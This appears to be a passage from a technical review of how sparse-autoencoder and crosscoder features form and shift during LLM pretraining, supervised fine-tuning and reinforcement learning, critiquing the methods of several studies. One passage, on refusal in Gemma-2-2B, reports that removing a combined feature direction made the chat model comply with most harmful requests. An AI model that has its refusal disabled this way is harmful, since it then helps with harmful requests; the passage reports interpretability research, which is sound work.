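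An untrained model can have features because even random weights give each token a characteristic activation. Xu and colleagues find features for single tokens, such as "century", from step 0. Features for concepts, which fire on several related tokens, form later, at around steps 5,000 to 11,000 in the examples they show.

To measure how far a feature has formed, they take the 25 places in the text where it fires most strongly at the end of training. They then check how similar the model's activations at those places were at an earlier step t:

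$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}\big(\mathcal{A}_i^t\big) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}\big(\mathcal{A}_{\text{random}}\big).$$

The first term is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these activations, and the second is the same average for randomly chosen places. Single-token features score high from the start, while concept features start low, then rise and level off, mostly without sudden jumps. Because the 25 places come from the final checkpoint, the measure can track how a surviving feature forms but can't detect features that disappear during training.

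Stecher and colleagues do count births and deaths, and they report that births per step fall about 40-fold in the first 1 percent of training. They have no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so they can only compare that whole interval with later ones. In their event table, births per step fall 44-fold from the first 1,000 steps to the next 9,000 in the larger model, and 75-fold in the smaller one. Because the second interval is nine times as long, the number of births falls only about fivefold in the larger model and eightfold in the smaller one, which is still a clear slowdown but a much less dramatic one.

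The table counts births and deaths by token, so broad features also get more weight. In the smaller model's first 1,000 steps, there are nearly six times as many births as deaths in the table, even though the number of live features fell slightly, from 3,327 to 3,198. The new features were evidently much broader than the ones they replaced, which makes the early burst look larger.

The choice of first checkpoint also affects how much turnover a study finds. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder to the weights of Pythia's readout, the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. In Pythia-1B, 24 percent of the features peaked early and then decayed. Leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02 percent. A study whose first checkpoint is a few hundred steps into training could therefore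 miss almost all of this early turnover.

It's uncertain how far the timing applies to other models. In Pythia, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, which includes the end of the learning-rate warm-up. In OLMo-2-7B, the change peaked at a similar fraction of training, 1 to 3 percent, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

### Simple features come first

Features that peak later tend to be more complex. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across many contexts). The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in peak time.

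The order is clearer for particular kinds of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model predict B after A if "A B" occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier research found that continuing a repeated sequence in this way depends on parts of the model that look at the previous token, so it makes sense that the previous-token features appeared first.

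Bayazit and colleagues give an example of a simple feature losing importance. They compared Pythia-1B checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word ending "-ists" had 45 percent of its measured effect at the first checkpoint, 41 percent at the second and 14 percent at the last.

A feature can also narrow as the model learns to use context. In one of Xu and colleagues' chains, a feature for the word "firm" at first responded to both "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end, its strongest examples were all about companies.

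Some apparent births and deaths come from the crosscoder itself. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all fired on long passages of repeated text, but each appeared and vanished abruptly in a different part of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more features, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 used just one of them. An analyst who counts each feature separately would record several births and deaths, even though the model represented the concept throughout. Ge and colleagues describe such splits as rare and find them mainly among features that fire often. The split features have slightly different firing patterns, so part of the change may be real refinement.

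### When does a feature settle?

Feature directions settle late in training. Xu and colleagues find that a feature's cosine similarity to its final direction starts low, rises quickly and then levels off. They call a feature "formed" once its meaning, as judged by a human reader, stays the same until the end of training, but even formed features keep changing direction.

This late drift is hard to interpret on its own. Each later SAE gets extra training, and in the null-step experiment extra training alone reproduced most of the drift. The judgement of a feature's meaning also relies on its strongest examples, so changes in its weaker responses might go unnoticed.

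The crosscoder gives better evidence that the model itself is changing, because it learns all the directions in a single training run. It also initialises each feature with the same direction at every checkpoint, which should favour stability if anything. Yet Ge and colleagues find the sharp turn near step 1,000 described earlier, followed by slower rotation. The final directions remain noticeably similar to those just after the turn.

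A rotation of the whole representation could produce such a turn without any change in what the model computes. One of their other measurements suggests that more was happening. For a feature with decoder vector w_i, they calculate a dimensionality,

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each, because they share one dimension. Rotating every vector together leaves these values unchanged. But around the turning point, the total over all features fell and then rose, eventually reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues think that the initialization features were compressed to make room for new ones.

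The independent SAEs of Stecher and colleagues show when firing patterns settle, which the crosscoder can't. The firing patterns of their long-lived features settled well before the directions did. By step 1,000, the patterns were already changing about as little between checkpoints as at the end of training.

To test how much the directions matter, they replaced the directions of the final model's long-lived features with those from step 1,000. Prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one. An increase of one nat means that the model's typical probability for the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7. Restoring the old encoder rows raised loss less, by 0.58 and 0.44 nats.

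Stecher and colleagues take this as evidence that the later adjustment of directions accounts for most of the features' importance. However, using the old directions did slightly more damage than removing the features. A vector that points the wrong way may disrupt later layers, in which case a random direction could do as much harm, but the study doesn't report that control.

Firing patterns at step 1,000 also partly predict which features will last. Given one future long-lived feature and one other feature, a classifier using these patterns ranks the long-lived one higher about 80 percent of the time. It is much less useful for finding long-lived features. In the smaller model, only four of its top 37 candidates were correct, though random guessing would find fewer than one.

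### How many features last?

Stecher and colleagues call a feature long-lived if its lineage holds at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They find 51 such features in Pythia-160M, 73 percent of which were present by step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 59 percent of which were present by then.

The definition favours early features, since a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't qualify. When the study requires a feature to appear at all six checkpoints, the share present by step 1,000 rises to 100 percent. This follows from the requirement itself, because any feature found at all six checkpoints must be present at step 1,000, but the paper presents it as support for early commitment.

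The number of long-lived features is also hard to reconcile with the survival rates. In the smaller model, 43 percent of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest quarter. A quarter of the 3,198 features is about 800, so around 340 should have survived in the broadest group alone. A table caption lists two further requirements, that a feature be high in the hierarchy and that its decoder direction sharpen steadily, which might explain why the reported number is lower. If the study applied the second requirement, some of the gradual settling of directions is also a result of selecting features that show it.

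### Do these features affect performance?

Ge and colleagues link individual features to three tasks: subject-verb agreement, copying a repeated pattern, and working out who receives something in a sentence. They estimate each feature's contribution from how the answer score changes with the feature's strength, then check the estimates by removing the top-ranked features. Removing a few dozen disrupts performance on all three tasks. Keeping only the top features restores performance on the first two but not on the third, which probably needs features outside the selected set.

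In agreement sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appear first. Features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb, or the end of that phrase, appear later. Three of these are each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the feature-level explanation of the task keeps changing after the model has started to learn it.

Stecher and colleagues test general prediction instead. They set every feature in a group to its average strength, in four layers at once, and measure how much the loss rises compared with a model running on the intact SAE reconstructions. The table shows the increase in nats, with 95 percent intervals. The less persistent features have the same rank in the hierarchy as the long-lived ones. The narrow features have no features below them in the hierarchy, and the study matches them to the long-lived ones by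 layer and firing rate.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Long-lived features matter most in both models, but removing features one at a time does not reveal this difference in importance. In the smaller model, the intervals for long-lived and less persistent features overlap a good deal. In the larger model, the narrow features also matter substantially, and more than the less persistent ones, so a feature's rank in the hierarchy does not reliably predict its importance.

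Most of the effect in the smaller model comes from features with little obvious meaning. Nineteen of the 51 fire on things like broken Unicode characters, fragments of Chinese characters and HTML separators. Removing only these 19 raises the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which include the recognizable grammar and discourse features, raises it by 0.001. The paper argues that its result holds without the 19, but going by these figures, very little of the ablation effect would remain. The long-lived features may be essential for handling text at a low level rather than as a backbone of concepts.

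### Could undertrained SAEs explain the results?

Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE for 4,000 steps of 64 activations, or 256,000 in total, although an appendix gives the total as 128,000. For Pythia-160M, each dictionary has 49,152 features, of which 32 are active on any token. With 256,000 activations, a feature would fire about 170 times on average during the SAE's training.

The smallest budget that Ghosh and colleagues tested was twenty times this size, and at that budget between 1 and 28 percent of features matched a well-trained reference. Gerasimov and colleagues started their comparison at 10 million tokens and found that the share of stable features was still growing, though more slowly, at 10 billion. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 percent of features were stable across seeds after a billion tokens with 64 active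 features, but almost none were with 256. With 64 active features, stability followed an S-shaped curve as training increased, so a very short run could fall on the flat early part.

The study counts a feature as live only if it fires on at least 0.5 percent of tokens. This gives some protection against undertraining, because a feature at that minimum would fire about 1,300 times in 256,000 activations and so get much more training than average. But the rule also limits the study to features that fire often. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, even stable features fired on only 0.44 percent of tokens on average, so the rule would exclude many of them.

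If undertraining added the same amount of noise at every checkpoint, it would create false births and deaths throughout and make the later slowdown harder to see. But retraining noise may be greatest near the start of pretraining, in which case it could exaggerate the early burst. The slowdown is probably real, because the crosscoder, which was trained on much more data, shows a similar pattern. The exact birth rates and the list of long-lived features are less certain.

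Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more seeds for the smaller model and two for the larger. The number of long-lived features held up, as did two other findings. Features that were broad from birth made up at least 70 percent of the long-lived group with every seed, and the gap between long-lived and less persistent features reappeared in every repeat on the larger model. They don't report whether the *same* features were long-lived each time. This is a particular concern because 29 of the smaller model's 51 long-lived features come from layer 2, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in early layers than in middle ones.

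The paper also mentions a check with a larger SAE training budget, but gives numbers only for layer 11 of the smaller model. This layer has no long-lived features. Its live features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's validation loss kept improving. Raising the SAE's budget to 1.28 million activations gave 38 live features at the end instead of 37, so the loss of features was not due to undertraining the SAE.

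Measurements made without an SAE support this. Over the same interval, the layer's largest activation values fell by a factor of seven, and the activations' effective number of dimensions fell from 84 to 28. The layer is a real exception to slow late refinement, but the check can't rule out that the larger budget would change the long-lived features in other layers.

The same check raises a concern that the ablations measure the importance of features in a model that the SAEs have already damaged. With the larger budget, the reconstruction score for layer 11 improved from −0.33 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 means nothing is lost and 0 is no better than replacing the layer with its average. In the larger model, even two layers that the study treats as working normally scored only 0.33 and 0.58.

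### Why does competence come later?

At step 1,000, the smaller model had 37 of its 51 long-lived features, but its prediction loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. At those losses, the typical probability it gave the correct next token was less than 0.7 percent at step 1,000 and about 5.5 percent at the end.

Ge and colleagues suggest that the first large drop in loss needs few of the features that emerge later. They compare the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens. The model learns both very early, and its loss approaches the best it could achieve from those frequencies alone. Further improvement requires more context, and emergent features begin to form around then. If so, a loss above 5 nats at step 1,000 is unsurprising, because the new features have only started to become useful.

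Part of the delay comes from the readout. He and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last activations of Pythia-6.9B to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. By step 512, the classifier was almost perfect, while the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance. Using the readout from any other intermediate checkpoint didn't help. The information was present, but not yet in a form the readout could use.

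A later readout sometimes improved prediction overall. In Pythia-1B, using the readout from step 1,000 reduced the loss by 1.50 nats on activations from step 256, but by only 0.15 nats on those from step 512. The readout had therefore almost caught up with the activations by step 512, at least in that model. If the same is true of Pythia-160M, a slow readout can explain only a small part of the gap of more than 2 nats that remained at step 1,000.

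The long-lived features had recognizable firing patterns early in training, but Pythia-160M came to depend on them more as training continued. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the ablation at successive checkpoints, the damage from removing these features generally increased, apart from a dip at step 120,000.

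## What does feature turnover show about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Shi and colleagues trained the same base models separately with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT replaced more features than RL and did more damage to the models' general abilities, but it is unclear whether the feature turnover caused the damage. Other studies suggest that both kinds of training mostly change when existing features fire, and that a small number of features account for much of the change.

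### The same base model trained in two ways

The two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, were trained on 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the base model learned to imitate those that reached the correct answer. For RL, the base model wrote eight solutions to each problem and got a reward when the final answer was correct. The RL method, GRPO, compares the eight solutions and makes the better ones more likely. Both kinds of training went through the problems once.

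The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a maths test and on three of the five general tests, along with the average over all five.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | ARC-Challenge | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 | 41.9 | 53.7 |
| after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 37.0 | 40.8 |
| after RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 42.5 | 55.6 |
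| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 | 34.4 | 32.6 |
| after RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 | 39.3 | 47.8 |

Most of Qwen2.5-7B's average loss from SFT comes from CommonsenseQA. Without that test, the loss falls from 12.9 points to 4.2. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so a score of 30 is not far above the 20 expected from guessing. The model still answers 79 percent of SciQ questions correctly, so its steep fall on CommonsenseQA may partly reflect trouble with the test's format rather than lost knowledge. Qwen3-4B already scored around chance on CommonsenseQA before training, so its score had little room to fall.

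Shi and colleagues attribute the differences entirely to the training method. However, the SFT runs used a learning rate fifty times as high as the RL runs, and they trained on text from another model, whereas the RL models trained on text they had generated. Either the higher learning rate or the source of the text could cause both more feature change and more forgetting.

### How many features changed?

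For each tuned model, the team trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of that model and its base. In every case, most features had a relative decoder norm near 0.5, meaning they were about equally strong in both models. After SFT, a substantial number were above 0.8, and some base features had nearly disappeared. After RL, very few features came close to either extreme. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the pairwise comparison on Llama 3.1 8B.

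Some of this gap may come from the measurement. The crosscoder's penalty can make a strengthened feature look new, as an earlier section explained, and SFT may only have strengthened more features than RL did. Half of the crosscoders' training text was long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which are probably more similar to the solutions used for SFT than to the RL models' own writing. The crosscoders also cover only the middle layer, and RL may make its largest changes closer to the output.

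### Does the top-50 list really keep changing?

The top-50 lists that Shi and colleagues compared between checkpoints show the opposite pattern. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early on, while lists from neighbouring RL checkpoints shared almost nothing until late in training.

The model that forgot more therefore had the steadier list. Shi and colleagues suggest that RL's continuing changes show that training stays sensitive to feedback, which may help the model generalize. If they are right, an analyst who treats a changing list as a warning would be mistaking a good sign for a bad one.

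But the RL lists may differ only because the separately trained crosscoders put the same features in different positions, as described earlier. The paper's appendix lists the crosscoders' training text, batch size, learning rate and penalty, but no seed or shared starting weights. The SFT lists overlap, which suggests that the crosscoders did start from the same weights, but Yeung's experiments show that even with an identical seed, some features would still end up in different positions.

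Even with perfect alignment, noise near the cut-off can reshuffle a top-50 list, and a simple model shows by how much. Shi and colleagues report that the number of features falls off roughly exponentially towards the extremes. Suppose that the number with a relative norm above s is proportional to e^(−s/τ), where a large τ means a long tail of distinctive features. Suppose also that each crosscoder measures every norm with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. A feature whose true norm is u standard deviations above the cut-off then makes one list with probability Φ(u), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and makes both lists with probability Φ(u)². Weighting by the number of features at each u gives the expected overlap:

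$$O = \frac{\int e^{-u\sigma/\tau}\,\Phi(u)^2\,du}{\int e^{-u\sigma/\tau}\,\Phi(u)\,du} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2\,\tau}\right).$$

With an error of 0.02, two lists share 89 percent of their features when the tail is long (τ = 0.1) and 16 percent when it is short (τ = 0.01). These numbers are illustrative, but in both cases the model has not changed between the two measurements. RL leaves a much shorter tail than SFT, so we should expect its list to be less stable even if its features are just as stable.

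A simple control would be to train two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint with different random seeds. If their feature lists also barely overlap, the low overlap between checkpoints is not evidence that RL keeps replacing features. The study also doesn't show how much its results would vary between training runs.

### One dictionary for a whole RL run

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of aligning features across checkpoints by training a single SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all the RL checkpoints, so every feature keeps the same direction throughout. Unlike an SAE trained only on the base model, this one can learn features that first appear during RL. The main experiment covers 13 checkpoints from 600 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The SAE has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active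 at a time, and reads layer 27 of 28.

The Jaccard similarity between the active features and those of the base model fell steadily from 1 to 0.716, which Du and colleagues describe as about 28 percent turnover. If the same number of features were active at the start and end of training, about 17 percent of the original features dropped out and an equal number of new ones replaced them. Only about ten features changed substantially in average strength. About 86 percent of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

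With directions held fixed, RL seems to make an early, concentrated change followed by slow adjustment, with no sign that the most important features keep being replaced. This result comes from a smaller model and a later layer than Shi and colleagues used, so it doesn't refute their finding, but it makes measurement noise a more likely explanation for why their feature lists changed during RL.

The changes were also largest near the output. A feature's average strength drifted by at most 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, but by up to 0.060 at layer 27, so a crosscoder on the middle layer could miss much of what RL does. The exact sizes are less reliable than the pattern, because another table in the paper gives drifts of up to 0.47 for individual features after GRPO on hard maths problems, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The SAE also leaves more than half of the variance unexplained,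 so much could change without affecting any feature.

Du and colleagues compared RL runs that used different algorithms and problems. The average rank correlation between the runs' patterns of drift was 0.42. The features that RL weakened were more consistent across runs than those it strengthened. Between GRPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, the Jaccard similarity was 0.61 for the most weakened features and 0.28 for the most strengthened. Because the comparison didn't include two runs of the same recipe, it's hard to know how much agreement to expect.

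### Formatting first, reasoning later

Most of the features that RL strengthened fire on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, or the symbols that mark off a formula. The features it weakened fire on things like the people, objects and units in a problem. One likely reason is that the model received a reward only if its answer was both correct and inside a particular wrapper.

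Du and colleagues therefore scored each solution both strictly, requiring the wrapper, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any form. They also tested whether the strengthened features cause the improvement by steering the base model, which means adding the features' decoder directions to its activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f .$$

Here S is the set of strengthened features, d_f is the decoder direction of feature f, and α sets the dose. The best dose was 10.

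| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Correct and wrapped (%) | Correct in any form (%) | Wrapper used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Before RL, steered at α = 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

RL more than tripled the strict score but raised the lenient score by only about three points. Steering reproduced both changes, and steering along random directions had no comparable effect. At twice the steering strength, the model solved almost nothing. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80 percent of RL's gain, but in these figures it does slightly better than RL. The confidence intervals are wide, so it seems safest to conclude only that steering recovers most or all of the gain from this short run.

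Longer training did improve the model's mathematics. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, and the model used the wrapper 98 percent of the time. The paper finds that formatting features change first and that features related to reasoning change later and by less. An analyst who judged progress by the amount of feature change would therefore conclude that most of it came in the first 50 steps, when the model was mainly learning how to format its answers.

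The base model could already solve many of the problems that RL seemed to teach. In a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues looked at 29 problems where the base model's most likely answer was wrong and the RL model's answer was right. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, succeeding on 23.5 percent of attempts on average. At least for these problems, RL made an existing ability more reliable.

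### Do the changed features cause the better scores?

Steering answers this question for formatting, and Shi and colleagues try to answer it for the general abilities that improve after RL on maths alone. For each of five general tests, they collected the questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. They kept the features that were stronger in the RL model at the last token of these questions and that met their threshold on all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

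Switching these features off in the RL models lowered accuracy on the selected questions by 14 to 46 points. Setting them to a high value in the base models raised accuracy by 12 to 56 points. On two tests not used to choose the features, LogiQA (logic) and PIQA (everyday physics), switching them off lowered accuracy by 12 to 25 points and turning them up raised it by 23 to 33.

These interventions are stronger evidence than the top-50 lists, because they change the features directly and don't depend on aligning separate crosscoders. But the choice of questions limits what they can show, because the RL model starts at 100 percent and the base model at zero, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. If turning up the features made the base model guess at random, it would gain about 25 points on LogiQA, which has four options per question, and 50 on PIQA, which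 has two. It gained 23 to 24 points on LogiQA and 28 to 33 on PIQA. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for SciQ, which also has four options, because the gains there were 38 and 56 points. The study does not report what happens when random features are changed by the same amount.

That control can make a difference. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* applied it to a Qwen3-4B model trained on maths with GRPO. The features specific to the tuned model reappeared when the crosscoder was retrained with new seeds. But in 100 paired comparisons, the effect of removing them was not detectably more specific to the task than the effect of removing random features of matched magnitude. This study chose features by their decoder norms, whereas Shi and colleagues chose theirs by how strongly they fired, so the results are compatible. A test of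 this size could also miss a modest effect.

More specific behaviour may be easier to trace to a few features. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, report that a small set of features specific to the RL model controls tool calling in Qwen2.5-3B. A tool call has to follow a strict format, so this finding fits the steering results above.

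Du and colleagues included controls when they looked for features behind arithmetic. They chose features that, among other criteria, were active in the base model's rare correct solutions and became stronger during RL. Removing these features from the RL model lowered the lenient score from 35.8 to 24.2 percent on GSM8K and from 20.8 to 11.7 percent on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed the scores by less than one percentage point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

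The reverse experiment largely failed. Holding the arithmetic features at a chosen strength in the base model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. During a long solution, these features stay active in the RL model but fade in the base model, and Du and colleagues suspect that adding a fixed direction can't replace the computation that sustains them. The ablations were inconclusive for the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. RL's effect on arithmetic seems to depend on these features without being fully explained by them.

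### Does fine-tuning create features or reuse old ones?

Chat models go through much more training than the maths models above, including SFT and often RL from human feedback. If that training created many new features, an SAE trained on the base model should reconstruct the chat model's activations badly. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each base model's SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token.

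Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 percent better than the transferred SAEs. The base features are therefore still useful after fine-tuning, and more of the loss comes from the change of text than from the change of model.

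Galichin and colleagues then looked at the tokens on which a model's base and chat activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up roughly 13 to 17 percent of tokens. On each token, they compared the sets of active features with the intersection ratio, which is the same formula as the Jaccard similarity. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. With 100 active features on each side, that means between 18 and 67 in common. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, and they call this "feature drift". (Their use of the term differs from that of Xu and colleagues, for whom drift is a change in a feature's direction.)

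To show that the base SAE captures what is specific to the chat model, they also calculate an explained ratio:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The measured ratios were 0.3 to 0.7, but a ratio below 1 is easy to get on the selected tokens. The base and chat activations there have a cosine similarity below 0.9, so the base activation misses at least 19 percent of the chat activation's squared length. An SAE that misses 10 percent would get a ratio of at most 0.53, regardless of what fine-tuning had done.

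Good reconstruction can't rule out new features either. A dictionary of 65,000 directions can approximate a new direction by combining old ones, and a new but rare feature would barely affect the average error. The low intersection ratios may also exaggerate the change, since TopK can switch features in or out after a small change in an activation. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also reports that a base model's raw activations can stay close to those of its fine-tuned version while the sparse codes diverge.

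The best evidence for reuse is a case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier work found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues looked for features of the base SAE that fire more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, in both the chat model and the base model. The top 64 features for each model had only 5 in common. A combination of the 64 chat-model features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base-model features.

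The combination was enough to control behaviour, although 0.51 is far from a perfect match. Removing it made the chat model comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless ones. The combination from the base model had a much weaker effect. Refusal in this model can therefore be built, at least partly, from directions the base SAE already contained.

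The experiment is less conclusive about whether fine-tuning changed when those features fire. The chat model processed each request inside its chat template, while the base model got the plain request followed by a line break, so some of the difference between the two lists could come from the format rather than fine-tuning. Running both models with both formats would help separate the two effects.

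### Can shifted features predict forgetting?

If fine-tuning mostly reuses features, the features it shifts may show which other abilities are at risk. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with worked solutions. They applied the same SAE before and after fine-tuning and ranked its 28,672 features by how much their activations changed. The top 100 accounted for 25 percent of the total change. Zeroing the most shifted features made accuracy on a maths test drop quickly, while zeroing random ones did not. Random features may seldom fire on maths problems, though, so features as active as the shifted ones would be a stricter control.

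The shifts can be partly predicted without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues put two solved LIMO problems in the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most, whereas two random lists would share fewer than one on average. Much of the change from fine-tuning therefore resembles what the original model already does when it sees a few examples.

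Du and colleagues found something similar for RL. The feature changes caused by adding examples to the prompt correlated with those caused by training at 0.46. On GSM8K, examples alone raised the base model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the RL model's 76.0 percent without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the RL model kept a clear lead, at 61.4 percent to 45.2.

To predict the effect on another subject, Zhang and colleagues take the 100 features D identified from the LIMO prompts and measure how much they respond to worked examples from that subject:

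$$\mathrm{STS} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{j \in D} \big(h_j(\text{examples}, x) - h_j(x)\big)^2 .$$

Here h_j(x) is the strength of feature j on a question x, and the average is over questions from the subject. A high score means the subject relies on features that fine-tuning is likely to change. In models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the score had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.81 with the size of the change in accuracy on subjects in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

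These correlations are probably higher than they would be across all 14 subjects, because the study used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. If it used four of each, a standard correction for this kind of selection lowers the correlation for Llama from 0.81 to about 0.75. Engineering also stands out in all three models. In Llama, it fell by 12.0 points, while the next largest fall was 5.7. With so few data points, a method that only singled out engineering could get a fairly high correlation.

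The score predicts how much accuracy will change, but not whether it will rise or fall. Nearly all of the changes were decreases. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy on a separate maths test from 74.7 to 81.3 percent, but lowered it by 2.9 points on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro and by 9.8 points on the engineering questions. A shift in maths features can therefore accompany better results on one set of maths problems and worse results on another.

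For RL, the prediction failed at first. Examples in the prompt poorly predicted which features GRPO would change, and the score correlated only weakly with the changes in accuracy. The correlation became strong when Zhang and colleagues used the features that had actually changed, but this required training the RL model first. The method could still remove the need to test the trained model on every subject.

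### Would limiting drift reduce forgetting?

A correlation between shifted features and lost accuracy doesn't show that preventing the shift would prevent the loss. The direct test is to penalize feature drift during fine-tuning. With a frozen SAE, the loss could be

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x \sum_i \big(z_i(x) - z_i^{0}(x)\big)^2 ,$$

where z_i and z_i⁰ are the strengths of feature i in the current model and the base model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

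A fair test of such a penalty compares models with the same gain on the target task, since a penalized model may forget less only because it has learned less. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning gains 6 points in maths and loses 10 in engineering, while the penalized version gains 3 and loses 4. If stopping ordinary fine-tuning halfway also gains 3 and loses 4, the penalty is no better than a shorter run.

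*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* suggests that this is a real problem, though it concerns movement in a model's weights, not in SAE features. Under fixed training conditions, task loss and general ability followed a shared curve, and many methods for stabilizing training mainly changed how fast the model moved along it. Models that moved equally far from their starting weights could also differ in how well they generalized. A penalty on total movement may therefore restrict harmless changes as much as harmful ones. A penalty on selected features could be more precise if the right features are chosen.

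Shi and colleagues' RL models kept their general abilities without any such constraint. Many RL recipes penalize departures from the base model's predictions, but theirs set this penalty to zero. The low learning rate and training on the model's own text might also explain why the models kept these abilities. A useful comparison would be an SFT run with the learning rate reduced until its features change as little as under RL. If the SFT model still forgets more than the RL models, the amount of feature change can't be the whole explanation.

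Zhang and colleagues tried two interventions, one on forgetting and one on features. In the first, they added 220 engineering and law examples to the maths data, in proportion to the two subjects' scores. This balanced performance on both subjects and reduced the gain in maths only from 6.6 to 5.4 points. In the second, they froze the model and trained only small added layers that read 3,000 selected features at each of five layers. Maths accuracy rose from 74.7 to 76.9 percent with the features they expected to shift, and fell to 74.0 percent with random ones. Training through the predicted features therefore worked better than training through random ones, but it achieved only a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The study reports only maths accuracy for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether restricting which features change also protects other subjects.

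## When do features change while behaviour does not?

Some changes in features never affect behaviour, because the model doesn't use those features or because other features compensate. Other changes affect behaviour only later in training. An unchanged behavioural score at one checkpoint is consistent with both cases, so distinguishing them requires training the model further or changing the features directly in an experiment. It also requires behavioural scores from the same checkpoints as the feature measurements. Without those scores, a study can show that two internal measures disagree, but not that behaviour stayed the same while features changed.

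### How flat is a flat score?

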